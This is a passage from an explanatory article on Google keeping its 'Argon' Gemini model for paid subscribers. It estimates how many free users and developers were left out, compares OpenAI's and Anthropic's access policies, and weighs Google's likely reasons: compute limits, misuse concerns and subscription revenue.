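OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, Argon's closest competitor on price, for paid ChatGPT plans, so people who didn't want to pay couldn't choose it over Argon. It is unclear which model free ChatGPT users had that week, so the free products can't be compared directly.

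OpenAI had previously given free users more access. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, they got the model on the first day, with a message limit and a smaller version once they reached it. Anthropic has tended to divide access by model class. In February 2026, for example, it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 the default for free users and kept the more capable Opus models for subscribers. If it also kept Opus 5.5 for subscribers in September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all charging for their strongest models when Argon came out.

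Free access to Argon could therefore have given Google an advantage over its rivals, but the lack of it probably didn't put Google behind them. Flash-Lite may have hurt Google's free product more, because someone comparing free chatbots in October would have judged Gemini by that model rather than Argon.

### How many people could not use it

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Google doesn't appear to publish the number of AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. In February 2026 Alphabet reported more than 325 million paid subscriptions across all its consumer services. That total included people who paid only for YouTube or storage, so it is a poor guide to how many could use Argon.

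The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users paid. If the same share of Gemini's users pay, Google has about 50 million subscribers, and about 950 million people have no plan at all. Fewer than 50 million could use Argon, because some subscribers have AI Plus, which doesn't include it. This is a rough estimate, but even if 20% of users had AI Pro or AI Ultra, 800 million would still have been left out.

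Some people had Argon without paying for it. AI Pro subscribers can share their plan with five others, and Google offered a limited number of scientists free use of Antigravity. A larger group may be in India, where in October 2025 Google and the telecoms company Reliance began offering customers of the Jio phone network 18 months of free AI Pro. Anyone who accepted would still have had the plan when Argon arrived. If the offer included new models, as AI Pro normally does, Argon may have reached far more people in India than bought subscriptions.

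It is harder to estimate how many of the others would have used Argon. Many people ask a chatbot for a recipe or a short email, which a smaller model can write well. But if one in 20 of the 950 million had tried Argon in a given month, that would be 47.5 million people, nearly as many as all the subscribers in the estimate above. Even modest interest among free users could have nearly doubled Argon's audience.

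Some people may also have used Argon without knowing it, through products that companies built on the API. Google has not published figures for this kind of use.

### What developers lost

For a developer with a budget, the price of trying Argon was a minor obstacle. The 20-call coding job cost $1.07 with caching in October, so ten trial runs would have cost less than $11 then and would cost about $21 now. A company deciding whether to build a product on the model would spend far more on its staff's time.

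The free tier matters more to people who have no budget or no suitable payment card. In another thread on Google's forum, *Gemini API Free Tier's Role*, a developer said they had spent a year recommending the free tier, mostly to students and new programmers. The developer also recalled that Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, had worried about beginners releasing an app and then receiving a very large bill. That can't happen on the free tier. On the paid tier, prepaid billing and spending caps now reduce the risk, but beginners still have to pay.

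Developers could build a first version with a free Flash model to check that the program worked, then switch to Argon later. But they had to pay to find out whether Argon could do a job that Flash couldn't, which is usually the reason for considering a more expensive model.

Since 12 November they have been able to test Hydrogen for free instead. Willison (2026), in *llm-gemini 0.37*, noted that Hydrogen's paid price was then only 25% below Argon's, so the free tier mattered more for someone with no money to spend. Willison also wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the 20-call job would cost about 23 cents even without caching, if it used the same number of tokens. Neither model is likely to match Argon on hard problems, but a student who has to pay for tokens anyway might well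 start with one of them and stay with that company.

These losses probably reduce Argon's revenue only slightly, since people without a budget would have bought few tokens. They could matter more over several years, because students who learn on one company's models may later choose them at work. Argon will leave the API on 15 December, so any long-term loss would affect the Gemini family as a whole.

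### Why Google might charge

Google doesn't appear to have explained why it left free users out. It has made public statements that fit some of the likely reasons, but other people inferred the link to Argon's lack of free access.

Limited computing capacity is the most convincing reason for keeping Argon paid-only. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors it expected computing supply to remain tight into 2026, though it was referring to its cloud business, not a particular model. The developer who wrote about the free tier's role accepted the earlier cuts for a similar reason, citing "fresh demand on a limited resource" after Google launched Gemini 3 and Antigravity.

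Argon's long reasoning makes this problem worse. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at its high thinking level, Argon generated 17,158 output tokens and took about two and a half minutes. This cost 17 cents in November and would cost 34 cents at the standard price. If 950 million free users each made one such request a month, the tokens would cost about $326 million at that price. Google's own costs are presumably lower, and most questions need less reasoning than a drawing. Still, Google would have had to set very tight limits to offer Argon to everyone, perhaps only a few answers a day for free users.

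Google announced Argon under the headline "Built to solve your hardest problems", which supports the view that most free users wouldn't have missed much. But Google also advertised improvements that anyone would notice. Oberoi lists better writing, less repetition and fewer clichés among them, and argues that people didn't need to be programmers to benefit.

Caution about misuse is a weaker explanation. Google gave it as a reason for the restricted preview in September, but on 13 October it dropped that restriction and let anyone with $20 and a payment card subscribe. Requiring payment does make opening hundreds of accounts more expensive, and it leaves a record of who the customer is. Google may have valued that, though it hasn't said so.

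Google also had a commercial reason to keep Argon for subscribers. Free users who lost the Pro model on 9 October could get a better one four days later by paying $19.99 a month. The forum user who complained about the API quota had suspected this motive a year earlier. The timing would be the same if Google had needed to free up computing capacity before a large release, so it doesn't show which reason mattered more.
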